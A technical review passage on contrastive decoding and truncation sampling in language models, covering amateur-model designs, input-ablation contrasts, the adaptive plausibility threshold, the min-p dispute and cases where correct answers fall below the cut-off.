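The evidence for choosing the layer afresh at every token is mixed. Chuang and colleagues compared it with choosing a layer at random on FACTOR, a test in which the model must prefer the correct continuation out of four. Random layers lowered the scores of the three larger LLaMA models by up to about eight points compared with ordinary decoding, but slightly improved the 7B model. A single fixed layer, picked on validation data, did a little better than choosing at every token in most of the FACTOR and TruthfulQA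 comparisons. However, the best fixed layer varied between two random samples of the same arithmetic problems, from the 10th in one to the 2nd in the other.

Newer models raise doubts about the first premise. Yu and colleagues found that early predictions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are nearly flat, and subtracting a completely flat prediction would leave the expert's ranking unchanged. If an early layer has no preference for "Seattle", subtracting its prediction can't help remove that preference from the expert.

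Sheng and colleagues take the opposite approach and train an amateur to be wrong by fine-tuning a copy of Llama2-7B on hallucinated answers, summaries and dialogues. During training, they also shift the numbers that represent the input words in the direction that makes the training answer hardest to produce, so that the copy learns subtler falsehoods than the training data contains. Decoding then subtracts this copy's predictions from those of the ordinary chat model.

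On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version, the chat model alone put a true answer first for 37.6 per cent of questions, and their method raised this to 50.1 per cent. DoLa scored 33.0 per cent and a small-model contrast 28.2 per cent, both below plain greedy decoding. Replacing the method's shifts with random ones lowered its score to 38.3 per cent, so the improvement depends on using the right shifts. Some of the advantage may come from selection, though, because the researchers trained amateurs on several subsets of the collection and report the best result for each benchmark.

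Another way to make the amateur is to remove a single ability from a model. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes DeCoRe, which does this by masking "retrieval heads", the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier in the text.

### Weakening the input

The other family of methods runs the same model twice, once on the intact input and once on a damaged version. This suits evidence-dependent tokens because, without the evidence, the model can only predict what usually follows such a prompt.

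Leng, Zhang and colleagues, in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, add random noise to an image until its details fade. Given a clear photograph of a black banana, the model assigns "black" a logit of 16.72 and "yellow" 11.27. With the noised image, the logits are 12.57 and 14.74, so the amateur ranks the usual colour of bananas first. The gaps between the clear and noised logits are 4.15 for "black" and −3.47 for "yellow", which easily satisfies the pairwise condition. But the model already ranked "black" first with the clear image, so the contrast only increases its lead. Their counts of invented objects support the first premise better, because they show that noise makes the model more likely to report objects that are common in the training images or that usually accompany what is in the picture.

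In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) left the photo unchanged and altered the instruction, putting a sentence such as "You are a confused object detector" before the request to describe the photo. The model then named more objects that were not there. This also happened when the added sentence was encouraging, so adding a sentence seems to have an effect apart from what the sentence means. Other researchers have removed the image entirely or contrasted narrower and wider views of it, according to *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024).

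Shi and colleagues' context-aware decoding applies this idea to text by withholding a document instead of an image. The expert receives a document and a question, and the amateur receives only the question. In their example, the document states that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many times Argentina has won, LLaMA still answers "Two", which was correct when its training data were collected. The amateur gives the same outdated answer, so the subtraction lowers its score. The gap between expert and amateur is essentially the log ratio that measures how much a token depends on the evidence. In the earlier example, where an article left "Seattle" at 48 per cent and "Olympia" at 45, any α above about 0.15 would put "Olympia" first.

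Shi and colleagues tested this on NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose supporting documents have a random name in place of the right answer. The model gets a point for repeating the random name. LLaMA-30B's score rose from 9.6 to 37.7 per cent. Its score also rose on the original questions with unaltered documents, from 23.8 to 34.0 per cent, but two FLAN-T5 models that had been trained on these questions lost one to three points on them. The NQ-Swap result shows that the method makes output more faithful to its source even when the source is false, which is appropriate for a summary but risky when the document is unreliable.

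In *PromptCD*, Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) keep the document and write two opposed prompts. The positive prompt tells the model to answer from the context, and the negative prompt tells it to rely on its own knowledge. To test the prompts, they tracked the logits of the two competing answers on questions whose context contradicts what the model learned. The negative prompt raised the logit of the remembered answer and had a negligible effect on that of the contextual answer. An amateur built this way should therefore meet both premises, at least for this kind of conflict.

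In one of their cases, a small correction may be enough. Llama2-7B-Chat had to name the official language of a Frenchman's country after reading that the official language of France is English. The context and the positive prompt raised the logit of "English" from 12.211 to 17.062 and lowered that of "French" from 19.266 to 17.578, which left "French" ahead by 0.516. Subtracting the prediction made without the context would put "English" ahead at any α above about 0.08, because the two predictions differ by 4.851 for "English" and −1.688 for "French".

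Random damage to the input may miss the evidence that matters. *MACD* (Xiao and Zhou, 2026) addresses this for models that answer questions about videos. A detector first finds the objects in each frame. The method then adjusts a mask over each object and frame to make the question as hard as possible for the model to predict from the video. It assumes that if masking something makes the question harder to predict, that thing is evidence for the answer. The amateur's input is the masked video.

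The comparison with plain noise supports their concern. On one general test of video understanding, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 63 per cent with ordinary decoding, 34 with the noise method and 70 with the targeted masks. On a test of invented events, Qwen3-VL-2B scored 60 per cent with ordinary decoding, 72 with noise and 82 with the masks. Human raters gave the targeted masks only 3.1 out of 5 for hiding the relevant evidence, against 2.4 for random masks of the same size, so the targeting is far from exact. It also depends on the detector, which may miss things without a clear outline, such as smoke or liquids.

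### Truth scores and refusals

On the open-answer version of TruthfulQA, a contrast can raise the truth score without producing more true answers. Chuang and colleagues ran this test on LLaMA models in 2023, using LLaMA-7B as the amateur for the small-model contrast and a fine-tuned GPT-3 as the judge. The table below gives their results for LLaMA-65B, plus two columns calculated from them.

| Decoding | Truthful | Informative | Refused | Judged false | True and informative (estimate) |
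|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.2% | 84.5% | 19.1% | 49.8% | 35% |
| Small-model contrast | 75.0% | 57.9% | 44.6% | 25.0% | 33% |
| DoLa | 54.3% | 94.7% | 4.8% | 45.7% | 49% |

The small-model contrast raised the truth score by 24.8 points and the refusal rate by 25.5. A refusal is the answer "I have no comment", which counts as true but uninformative. The last column estimates the share of answers that are both true and informative by subtracting the share of uninformative answers from the share of true ones, assuming that nearly all uninformative answers count as true. For ordinary decoding and DoLa, the estimates are close to the combined scores Chuang and colleagues published, 34.8 and 49.2. Their score for the small-model contrast, 43.4, matches the product of the average truth and informativeness scores, which would be 42.4 for ordinary decoding. When both are scored the same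 way, the small-model contrast probably produced slightly fewer true and informative answers than ordinary decoding.

The contrast halved the share of false answers, which is useful if a user would rather get no answer than a wrong one. But it replaced false answers mainly with refusals, when according to the argument from the two premises it should replace them with true answers.

Chuang and colleagues suspect that the refusals come from a difference in how well the two models follow instructions. The prompt mentions "I have no comment" as a possible answer, and larger models follow such an instruction better than LLaMA-7B does. The expert would then give the words of the refusal a much higher probability than the amateur would, and the subtraction would promote them over both "Seattle" and "Olympia". Nobody tested this explanation directly, but it fits the formula, which amplifies any difference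 between the two predictions, whether or not it concerns facts. If the explanation is right, a refusal produced this way is poor evidence that the model lacks the answer.

DoLa had the opposite effect on refusals. LLaMA-65B answered far more questions with it, and most of the additional answers seem to have been true. But answering more lowered LLaMA-33B's truth score, which fell from 62.5 to 56.4 as its refusals dropped from 38.1 to 8.2 per cent. When asked about the effects of red shoes, for example, LLaMA-33B declined to comment without DoLa, which the judge scored as true, but with DoLa it answered that red shoes make it harder to hide, which the judge scored as false.

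Refusals were still common in the 2025 tests by Sheng and colleagues on Llama 2 models. The small-model contrast got the highest truth score of the three methods they compared, 70.2 per cent, but only 42.3 per cent of its answers were informative and 30.0 per cent were refusals. They warn that refusals may have inflated this truth score. With the amateur they trained themselves, the model scored 68.1 per cent for truth and 79.7 per cent for information but refused 23.1 per cent of the questions. They don't give figures for the model without a contrast, so it is unclear how many of these refusals the subtraction caused.

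## The adaptive plausibility threshold

Subtracting the amateur's prediction can go wrong with both very improbable and very probable tokens. Li and colleagues illustrate the first case with a text about Hawaii. The expert assigns the nonsensical token "Net-Message" a probability of only 3 × 10⁻⁹, but the amateur assigns it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, tens of thousands of times less. The difference between the log probabilities is 10.6, the highest of any candidate, so subtraction alone would choose "Net-Message" over the correct "1961".

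The opposite failure affects the word "unicorn", which the tokenizer splits into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability close to 0.99. The contrast is therefore only 6 × 10⁻⁴, and bad continuations score much higher.

One rule prevents both failures. Before comparing the two predictions, it drops every candidate whose expert probability is too far below that of the top candidate. When Li and colleagues took the rule out of their method, the output of GPT-2 XL fell apart. Its score on MAUVE, which measures similarity to human text on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped from 0.92 to 0.01. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable another language model rates the text, rose from about 18 to 200,000. (An appendix table gives far milder figures for the same test, but they repeat the row above digit for digit, which looks like a copying error.)

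### The rule and what follows from it

A candidate $x$ stays in the candidate set only if

$$p_{\text{exp}}(x) \ge \beta \, p_{\text{exp}}(\text{top})$$

where β lies between 0 and 1. The amateur plays no part in this test. At β = 0 every token stays, and at β = 1 only the top one does. Li and colleagues use 0.1 throughout and write α for this setting. Many later papers call it β and keep α for the contrast strength, as do Huang and Chen (2025), in *Delta*, a method whose amateur sees the prompt with random tokens masked.

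The rule has a simpler form in logits. Two tokens at the same step share the same softmax denominator, so it cancels when one probability is divided by the other. Taking logarithms leaves

$$\ell_{\text{exp}}(\text{top}) - \ell_{\text{exp}}(x) \le \ln(1/\beta)$$

At β = 0.1, a candidate may trail the top one by at most 2.30 logits. In the invented example about the capital of Washington State, the top candidate is "Seattle", followed by "Olympia" (0.5 logits behind), "the" (1.5), "not" (4.0) and "purple" (5.0). The threshold therefore keeps "Seattle", "Olympia" and "the". With "purple" removed, even the first scoring rule, which ranks candidates only by the gap between expert and amateur, puts "Olympia" first. The threshold also removes "not", which could have started a true sentence.

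The cut-off can never exceed β, because the top probability can't exceed 1. A token with a probability of β or more is therefore safe at any step. (The exact limit is slightly lower, β/(1 + β), since the token and its leading rival have to share the total of 1.)

If the top probability is above 1/(1 + β), the top token is the only one kept. The other tokens together have less than β times its probability, so none of them can reach the cut-off. This solves the problem with "unicorn", because a lone candidate ranks first however low its contrast.

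The rule also limits the size of the candidate set. Each surviving rival needs a probability of at least β × p(top), and the rivals have only 1 − p(top) to share. The number of survivors is therefore at most

$$1 + \frac{1 - p(\text{top})}{\beta\,p(\text{top})}$$

| β | Largest logit gap allowed | One survivor if the top probability exceeds | Most survivors, top at 50% | Most survivors, top at 5% |
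|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 90.9% | 11 | 191 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 83.3% | 6 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 66.7% | 3 | 39 |

The actual set is often smaller than these limits allow. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) work through a peaked distribution whose five leading tokens have 80, 7, 3, 2 and 1 per cent. At β = 0.1 the cut-off is 8 per cent, so only the top token stays, although 80 per cent is well short of 90.9. In a flat distribution where the top token has 5 per cent, such as the choice of a name for a new character in a story, the cut-off would be 0.5 per cent, so a token with 0.6 per cent would stay even though one with 7 per cent is removed from the peaked distribution.

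### Protecting easy tokens without labels

The adaptive plausibility threshold works without identifying the type of the next token, which a decoding rule can't do reliably. If the expert gives "is" a probability of 95 per cent after "The capital of Washington State", no other token passes the threshold at β = 0.1, so the subtraction can't change the choice. The same goes for "Prize" after "Nobel" when a model is restating a question, and for the last piece of a long name. The threshold probably protects most function and copied tokens in this way, because they tend to be easy to predict.

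The protection covers function tokens only where the expert predicts them confidently, though. At the step where "Seattle" leads with a probability of 53.9 per cent, "the" has 12 per cent, so it is ranked by its contrast, as the place names are.

Li and colleagues argue that confidence is the right signal. In their account, the expert assigns high probability to easy choices, but when it shares a fault with the amateur, it also gives probability to better alternatives. This is plausible for the repetition they wanted to reduce, but a model can be confident and wrong about facts. If the expert gave "Seattle" 92 per cent, "Seattle" would be the only candidate at β = 0.1, and the amateur's probabilities could not change the choice.

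The threshold also does not test for truth. The top token passes at every β, whether it is true or false, and a false token ranked below it passes if its probability is close enough to the top token's. In the earlier case of "French" and "English", the remembered answer still ranked first despite the context. Bi and colleagues list two similar cases, and the remembered answer would pass in all three.

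The threshold can remove answers that the context supports. "English" trails by about half a logit, so it would pass even at β = 0.5. "Arabic" trails "Spanish" by 1.294, so it would pass at 0.1 or 0.2 but not at 0.5. "Australia" trails "Europe" by 4.636, so even a threshold of 0.1 would remove it before the subtraction could promote it.

### Other ways to cut the tail

The common truncation rules set the cutoff differently. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) proposes judging them by how well they undo smoothing. It treats a model's prediction as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution, which keeps any word's probability from falling close to zero.

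A truncation rule shouldn't cut a word with substantial probability, because smoothing spread over tens of thousands of words can't raise any one word's probability by much. When every word has a low probability, the rule should cut only those that are low compared with the rest.

Their simplest method, ε-sampling, keeps every word above a fixed probability ε. Their preferred one, η-sampling, lowers the cut-off when the distribution is flat:

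$$\eta = \min\left(\varepsilon,\ \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,e^{-h}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the entropy of the prediction, and ε is about 0.0009. The table shows five rules applied to two distributions. The peaked one is Nguyen and colleagues' example, with the missing 7 per cent of the probability spread evenly over 700 more tokens. The flat one is invented and gives each of 2,000 tokens a probability of 0.05 per cent.

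| Rule | Tokens kept, peaked | Tokens kept, flat |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 3 | 1,800 |
| ε-sampling, ε = 0.0009 | 5 | 0 |
| η-sampling, ε = 0.0009 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Adaptive threshold, β = 0.1 | 1 | 2,000 |

Top-k keeps 45 very improbable tokens in the peaked case and discards 1,950 tokens in the flat case that are as good as those it keeps. The fixed cut-off of ε-sampling removes every token when the distribution is flat enough, so a working program would need to keep at least one. The adaptive threshold is the strictest rule in the first column and ties with η-sampling as the most permissive in the second.

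The adaptive threshold thus satisfies the second of Hewitt and colleagues' principles but violates the first. Their main criticism of nucleus truncation also applies to it. When a document opens with "Donald", GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so nucleus truncation at p = 0.95 excludes every other continuation. The adaptive threshold at β = 0.1 does the same, because it excludes all other tokens whenever the top one has a probability above 0.909. In the peaked example it is stricter than nucleus truncation, since it also drops the tokens with 7 and 3 per cent.

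Contrastive decoding needs some of this strictness to protect words like "unicorn". But a token with a probability of 7 per cent is hardly noise, and it could be the right answer when the model has to state a fact.

*Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (2026) points out that most of these rules rank the vocabulary by probability and differ only in where they cut off the list, so of any two candidate sets at the same step, one contains the other. Typical decoding is an exception because it also avoids words that are too predictable and, as Hewitt and colleagues note, can remove even the most probable one.

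### Min-p and the order of temperature and threshold

Min-p sampling uses the adaptive threshold without an amateur model. It rescales the probabilities of the tokens that pass the threshold and draws one at random. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) formally defines min-p with the same inequality as Li and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues, who introduced min-p in a research paper after hobbyists had already adopted it, acknowledge the similarity and call their version much simpler because it uses the threshold alone.

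Without a contrast, the threshold affects only sampling, because greedy decoding takes the top token, which the threshold never removes. This may be why Huang and Chen, who combine the threshold with a contrast, raised accuracy on TriviaQA quiz questions from 35.4 to 43.2 per cent with sampling but left it at about 48 per cent without sampling.

Sampling usually involves a temperature, and the result depends on whether the program applies it before or after the threshold. If the threshold comes first, it sees the original probabilities, and the temperature only reshapes what is left. If the temperature comes first, it divides every logit by $T$, so the permitted gap in the original logits becomes

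$$\ell_{\text{exp}}(\text{top}) - \ell_{\text{exp}}(x) \le T \ln(1/\beta)$$

Applying temperature before the threshold keeps the same candidate tokens as applying a threshold of $\beta^T$ to the original probabilities. At β = 0.1, a temperature of 2 relaxes the threshold to 0.01, and a temperature of 0.5 tightens it to about 0.32.

| Order, with β = 0.1 | Candidates kept in the Washington example |
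|---|---|
| Threshold first, any temperature | Seattle, Olympia, the |
| Temperature first, T = 0.5 | Seattle, Olympia |
| Temperature first, T = 2 | Seattle, Olympia, the, not |

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate min-p with a sentence about rainbows that ends "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". At $T = 1$, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3 per cent and "sunlight" 1.3 per cent. They raise the temperature to 3 before applying the threshold, which changes the probabilities to 34.4 and 8.1 per cent. Both tokens pass a threshold of 0.1, and after rescaling, "sunlight" has a 19 per cent chance of being drawn. If they had applied the threshold first, "light" would have been the only candidate, and the temperature would have made no difference.

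The same happens in the paper's fantasy story example. All six listed continuations of "The battle that ensued" survive when temperature is applied before the threshold, but only "was" and "lasted" would survive if the threshold were applied first.

Software packages differ on whether they truncate or apply the temperature first. Nguyen and colleagues found that Hugging Face's Transformers library, which they had used for their first study with human raters, truncates first, while the vLLM library applies the temperature first. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) adds that llama.cpp, another widely used program, truncates first by default. When samplers are run on different software, differences in their results may therefore come from the software.

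Two methods from 2026, p-less sampling and Min-k, avoid the issue by using a cut-off that temperature doesn't change. Min-k looks for a sharp drop, or "cliff", in the ranked logits. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) acknowledges that any aggressive truncation might still remove a correct answer rare enough to look like noise.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both the quality and diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. Their main test used Mistral 7B on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

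| Temperature | GPQA, nucleus | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, nucleus | GSM8K, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 24.8 | 28.1 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2.0 | 6.5 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Min-p clearly loses less accuracy than nucleus truncation as the temperature rises. But guessing would score 25 per cent on GPQA, so Mistral 7B did at best little better than chance at any temperature. The near-zero scores for nucleus truncation suggest that the model had stopped producing usable answers. On GSM8K, greedy decoding solved 39.4 per cent of the problems, more than any sampling setting in the table.

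A much higher β improves accuracy at high temperatures, but it does so by making sampling almost greedy. At a temperature of 3, Mistral 7B solved 13.3 per cent of the GSM8K problems with β = 0.3 and 40.4 per cent with β = 0.7.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and concluded that it doesn't support the claims. They began with the human study, in which 54 people rated stories written by Llama 3 70B. The raters had also scored plain sampling without truncation, but the original paper left out these scores, a third of the data. (A later version includes them.)

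The paper had also pooled all the settings into a single statistical test, including a nucleus setting of p = 0.1 that was bound to produce monotonous stories. Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 separate tests on the high-diversity settings. Min-p did significantly better in five of them, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests.

They then ran GSM8K on Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma models at 31 temperatures, with six settings each for top-k, nucleus and min-p. Trying more settings tends to raise a method's best score, so they compared the samplers after an equal number of tries. Min-p did about as well as the others or slightly worse. Nguyen and colleagues objected to the prompt format. With the format they recommended, min-p led on two of 12 models.

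In another test, where a language model judged creative writing, the original paper reported the better of two scores for min-p and the worse of two for nucleus truncation. Nguyen and colleagues also withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p. That figure came from a text search with many false matches.

In reply, Nguyen and colleagues ran a second human study, this time using vLLM and longer stories. At a temperature of 3, min-p with β = 0.1 scored 5.80 out of 10 for quality, while nucleus truncation with p = 0.9 scored 1.23. At a temperature of 1, however, min-p scored 7.57 and sampling without truncation scored 7.43.

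Schaeffer and colleagues observe that min-p outperforms other samplers only at settings where its own ratings are lower than they were at a lower temperature. The clearest sign that raising the temperature helps is min-p's reported diversity rating, which rises from 6.63 at a temperature of 1 to 7.80 at 2 (with β = 0.05). According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the raw data give 5.80 for the second figure, which would mean the rating fell.

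Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a fair comparison. Nguyen and colleagues compare samplers at the same temperature, because users often choose a temperature and keep it, while Schaeffer and colleagues compare each sampler's best results. Users who insist on a temperature of 2 have good reason to use min-p, but those willing to lower the temperature gain little from it.

The critique's new benchmark runs cover only GSM8K, and its authors say that more research is needed to establish that all samplers perform equally well after equal tuning. Later results at ordinary temperatures are consistent with the critique so far. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* reports that, in the evaluation of Min-k, top-k, nucleus truncation and min-p scored within a point of one another on GSM8K at a temperature of 1, and the samplers' scores diverged only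 at temperatures above 2.

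## When the correct answer falls below the threshold

The adaptive plausibility threshold removes improbable tokens, and sometimes the correct answer is one of them. Suppose a model strongly favors a wrong answer for the capital of Washington State. The probabilities below are invented, and the "nonsense token" stands for any word that can't sensibly follow "The capital of Washington State is". The remaining probability goes to many other tokens, each too improbable to matter here.

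| Next token | Expert | Amateur | Expert probability relative to the top candidate | Log ratio, expert to amateur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 70% | 80% | 1 | −0.13 |
| Olympia | 5% | 1% | 0.071 | 1.61 |
| Nonsense token | 3.6% | 0.1% | 0.051 | 3.58 |

The contrast does help "Olympia" against "Seattle", because the amateur prefers "Seattle" by 80 to 1 and the expert by only 14 to 1. But the nonsense token has a higher log ratio than either city. If the program ranks candidates by log ratio alone, β decides the outcome:

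- At β = 0.1 the cut-off is 7 per cent. "Olympia" goes, and "Seattle" wins as the only candidate left.
- At β = 0.05 the cut-off is 3.5 per cent. All three candidates stay, and the nonsense token wins.
- "Olympia" wins only if β lies between about 0.051 and 0.071.

This window exists only because "Olympia" is slightly more probable than the nonsense token. If the nonsense token had a probability of 6 per cent, every β that kept "Olympia" would also keep it. The window also applies only to this step, whereas a user normally sets one β for a whole text.

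The rule that adds α times the gap to the expert's own logit is more cautious. With β at 0.06 and α at 1, "Seattle" scores −0.49 and "Olympia" −1.39 (using log probabilities for logits), so the false answer wins even though the true one has passed the threshold. The expert alone scores "Seattle" 2.64 logits above "Olympia", and each unit of α reduces that lead by 1.74, so "Olympia" needs an α of about 1.5 to win. If β is too low to exclude the nonsense token, raising α makes things worse, because that token overtakes "Seattle" at an α of only 0.8.

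At α = 1, a candidate overtakes the expert's most probable token only if the amateur's odds against the candidate exceed the square of the expert's odds. "Olympia" would need odds above 196 to 1, but the amateur's odds are only 80 to 1. A token exactly at a threshold of 0.1 would need odds above 100 to 1. Most tokens that this threshold removes would therefore have lost anyway at α = 1. The exceptions are tokens to which the amateur assigns extremely low probability, which could be difficult facts or nonsense.

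### Why a correct answer can be improbable

A confident misconception, as in the table, is the hardest case for the threshold. *ECD* (Sui, Xu and colleagues), which presents a method for answering questions from retrieved documents, gives the example of a model that names a former American president as the current one. The model's knowledge is out of date, but it predicts the wrong name as confidently as it would the right one. If the prediction is confident enough, no other candidate passes the threshold.

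With a rare fact, such as a birthday missing from the training data, the model instead spreads its probability over many dates. If the top date has 1 per cent, the cut-off at β = 0.1 is 0.1 per cent, so a date with an even share of the year (0.27 per cent) passes. The threshold does no harm here, but no decoding rule could pick out the right date anyway.

An answer's probability can also be split among several wordings. Suppose a false answer has one obvious wording with a probability of 30 per cent, while the true answer can begin in 20 ways, each with 2.5 per cent. The true answer has a total probability of 50 per cent, but a threshold of 0.1 removes all 20 openings because each falls below 3 per cent, a tenth of the top probability. The threshold works better when all the leading candidates are correct. Sui and colleagues give the example of a question about the main programming languages,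 to which "Java", "C++" and "Python" are all good answers. If the three have about the same probability, they all pass.

A correct name can also fall below the threshold because the model generates it in pieces. The first piece has to pass the threshold, even if the model would complete the name almost perfectly afterwards. That piece's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the words it could begin. "San" could begin dozens of city names, while an unusual first piece may begin only one. The threshold can therefore keep a piece that leads mostly to wrong names and remove the only piece that leads to the right one.

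The first token may not be part of the answer. *Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which Qwen3-8B wrongly refused a harmless question about a video game. The "I" that opened the refusal had a probability of 60.80 per cent and "Sure" had 0.41 per cent, so only a β below about 0.007 would have kept "Sure".

### Small losses over a long answer

A threshold acts at every step, so even a rare mistake matters in a long text. If it removes a token that the answer needs at a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the steps, and the steps are independent, the chance that $n$ steps all escape is

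$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

If the threshold has an independent 1 per cent chance of excluding the correct token at each step, the chance of keeping the correct token at every step is 37 per cent over 100 steps. If the chance of exclusion is 0.1 per cent, the figure is 61 per cent over 500 steps.

The same arithmetic also supports truncation. Li and colleagues point out that longer samples are more likely to include an unlucky draw. If the incoherent tail of a distribution holds 0.5 per cent of the probability at each step, a text of 256 tokens, the length they generated in their tests, has a 72 per cent chance of containing at least one token from that tail.

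These figures probably overstate both dangers. At most steps a writer can use another word without making the sentence false, and one odd word doesn't necessarily ruin a text. The losses that matter occur mostly at a few steps, such as when the model has to name a city.

None of these papers counts how often the correct token falls outside the candidate set. Finlayson and Koller came closest by measuring how many of 10,000 tokens of human-written web text different truncation rules would have rejected. They used this "human-text rejection rate" to compare methods at equal strictness, but did not include the adaptive threshold. Rejecting the human writer's word is also not necessarily an error, because other words may be correct. A direct count would need questions with known answers and, for every correct opening, its probability relative to the top token's at the deciding step. These relative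 probabilities would show how many answers each value of β removes.

### Would the model have chosen it anyway?

One defense of the threshold is that greedy decoding would never have chosen the removed tokens anyway. The threshold can lose only correct answers that a contrast would have promoted or that repeated sampling would have found.

The threshold can do considerable harm when a model is sampled repeatedly. At 5 per cent, "Olympia" has a 64 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 20 independent draws, but setting β = 0.1 reduces that chance to zero. Even without the threshold, someone would have to recognise the right answer among the 20, because a majority vote would choose "Seattle".

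In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) partly tested how much lies below the top-ranked token. They gave language models a question followed by "A:" and no instruction to reason. They then took the ten most probable first tokens, rather than only the top one, and continued each greedily to produce ten answers.

When asked for the price of 16 glasses that cost $5 each, with every second glass at 60 per cent of that price, Google's PaLM-2 Large answered $60 with greedy decoding. When it started from the tenth-ranked first token, "We", it wrote out the calculation and reached the correct answer, $64. When asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, the model answered odd with greedy decoding, but starting from the fourth-ranked token it wrote "1964, an even year".

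To choose among the ten answers, Wang and Zhou measured how far the top token was ahead of the runner-up, averaged over the tokens of the final answer:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|\text{answer}|}\sum_{t \in \text{answer}} \left[p_t(\text{top}) - p_t(\text{second})\right]$$

The lead was 0.029 for the greedy answer, $60, and 0.994 for $64. Of the paths with the largest lead on the first 100 problems of GSM8K, 88 per cent contained written-out reasoning. The table gives PaLM-2 Large's accuracy on those problems and on the birth-year questions.

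| How the answer was chosen | GSM8K, first 100 | Even or odd year |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44% | 57% |
| Most probable of ten paths | 37% | 55% |
| Most probable per token of ten paths | 51% | 57% |
| Largest lead in the final answer | 72% | 95% |

So correct answers often followed first tokens that greedy decoding ignores, and the probability of the whole path poorly predicted which paths were correct. Ordinary sampling recovered few of these answers. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B solved 9.9 per cent of the problems with greedy decoding and 6.4 per cent with nucleus truncation. Taking a majority vote over ten samples raised this to 12.9 per cent, while continuing from the ten alternative first tokens raised it to 25.1 per cent.

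These results weaken the defence without showing that a threshold of 0.1 would have removed the useful tokens, because Wang and Zhou give their ranks and not their probabilities. The ranks do set a limit. For the tenth token to pass, it and the eight tokens between it and the leader each need at least β times the leader's probability, so

$$p(\text{top}) \le \frac{1}{1 + 9\beta}$$

At β = 0.1, "We" could have passed only if the top first token had a probability of no more than about 53 per cent. For the fourth-ranked token in the Nicolas Cage example, the limit is about 77 per cent. Wang and Zhou attribute the failure of sampling to the model's strong tendency to answer directly, which suggests that the useful openings had low probability. But several direct openings may have shared the remaining probability, in which case none of them was necessarily dominant.

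Even if "We" had passed the threshold, contrasting the expert with the amateur would not necessarily have selected it, because the amateur might assign it as high a probability as the expert does. "We" is a function token with no information about glasses, and it was valuable because of the calculation that followed. Wang and Zhou found it useful only because they generated the whole answer before judging it.

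Early removals seem to do the most damage. Once a path began with the wrong answer "5", branching at later tokens rarely led to the correct answer. On the birth-year questions, though, branching mid-sentence could still help. Harder arithmetic also required more alternatives because the correct paths ranked lower.

Much of this loss disappears if the model reasons by default. Instruction tuning, a later training stage, raised Mistral-7B's greedy score on GSM8K from 9.9 to 31.2 per cent and cut the gain from alternative first tokens from 15.2 points to 7.0. The number of alternatives also mattered less for tuned models, presumably because training had moved the good openings up the ranking. A prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning raised PaLM-2 Large's score on the full benchmark from 34.8 to 75.1 per cent, compared with 63.2 per cent through alternative first tokens. The untuned Mistral-7B,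 however, scored only 17.5 per cent with the prompt, compared with 25.1 per cent through alternative first tokens.

A later method, *GCoT-Decoding* (2026), addresses a weakness in this search. The top-ranked first tokens often lead to nearly identical wrong answers, so trying them in order wastes most of the attempts. *GCoT-Decoding* instead picks first tokens whose ranks are Fibonacci numbers, continues each greedily, and then branches again at the first point of low confidence on each path. The tenth such rank is 89. A token that far down could pass a threshold of 0.1 only if the top token had a probability of about 10 per cent or less, so a strict threshold can remove the tokens this search is meant to try.

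### What truncation can guarantee

Finlayson and Koller's proof that truncation can exclude every token with zero true probability depends on an assumption about the model's errors. Let $p^*_i$ be the true probability of token $i$ in text and $\hat p_i$ the model's estimate. Suppose that the model never gives any token less than a fraction $e^{-\delta}$ of its true probability. Then it can't overestimate a token by much either:

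$$\hat p_i - p^*_i \le 1 - e^{-\delta}$$

Probabilities add up to one, so if the model gives one token too much probability, it must give the others too little. The true probabilities of the others add up to at most 1, and the model underestimates that total by at most a fraction $1 - e^{-\delta}$. The model therefore never gives a token whose true probability is zero more than $1 - e^{-\delta}$, and a cut-off at that level removes all such tokens.

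The guarantee assumes that the model's errors are small, which is not true of misconceptions. Larger errors require a higher cut-off. If the model may understate a probability by 5 per cent of its value, the cut-off has to be 5 per cent, and if it may understate one by half, the cut-off has to be 50 per cent. In the Washington example, suppose people continue the phrase with "Olympia" 60 per cent of the time. The model's 5 per cent is then a twelfth of the true value, and the proof would require a cut-off of about 92 per cent, which is higher than even the probability the model gives "Seattle".

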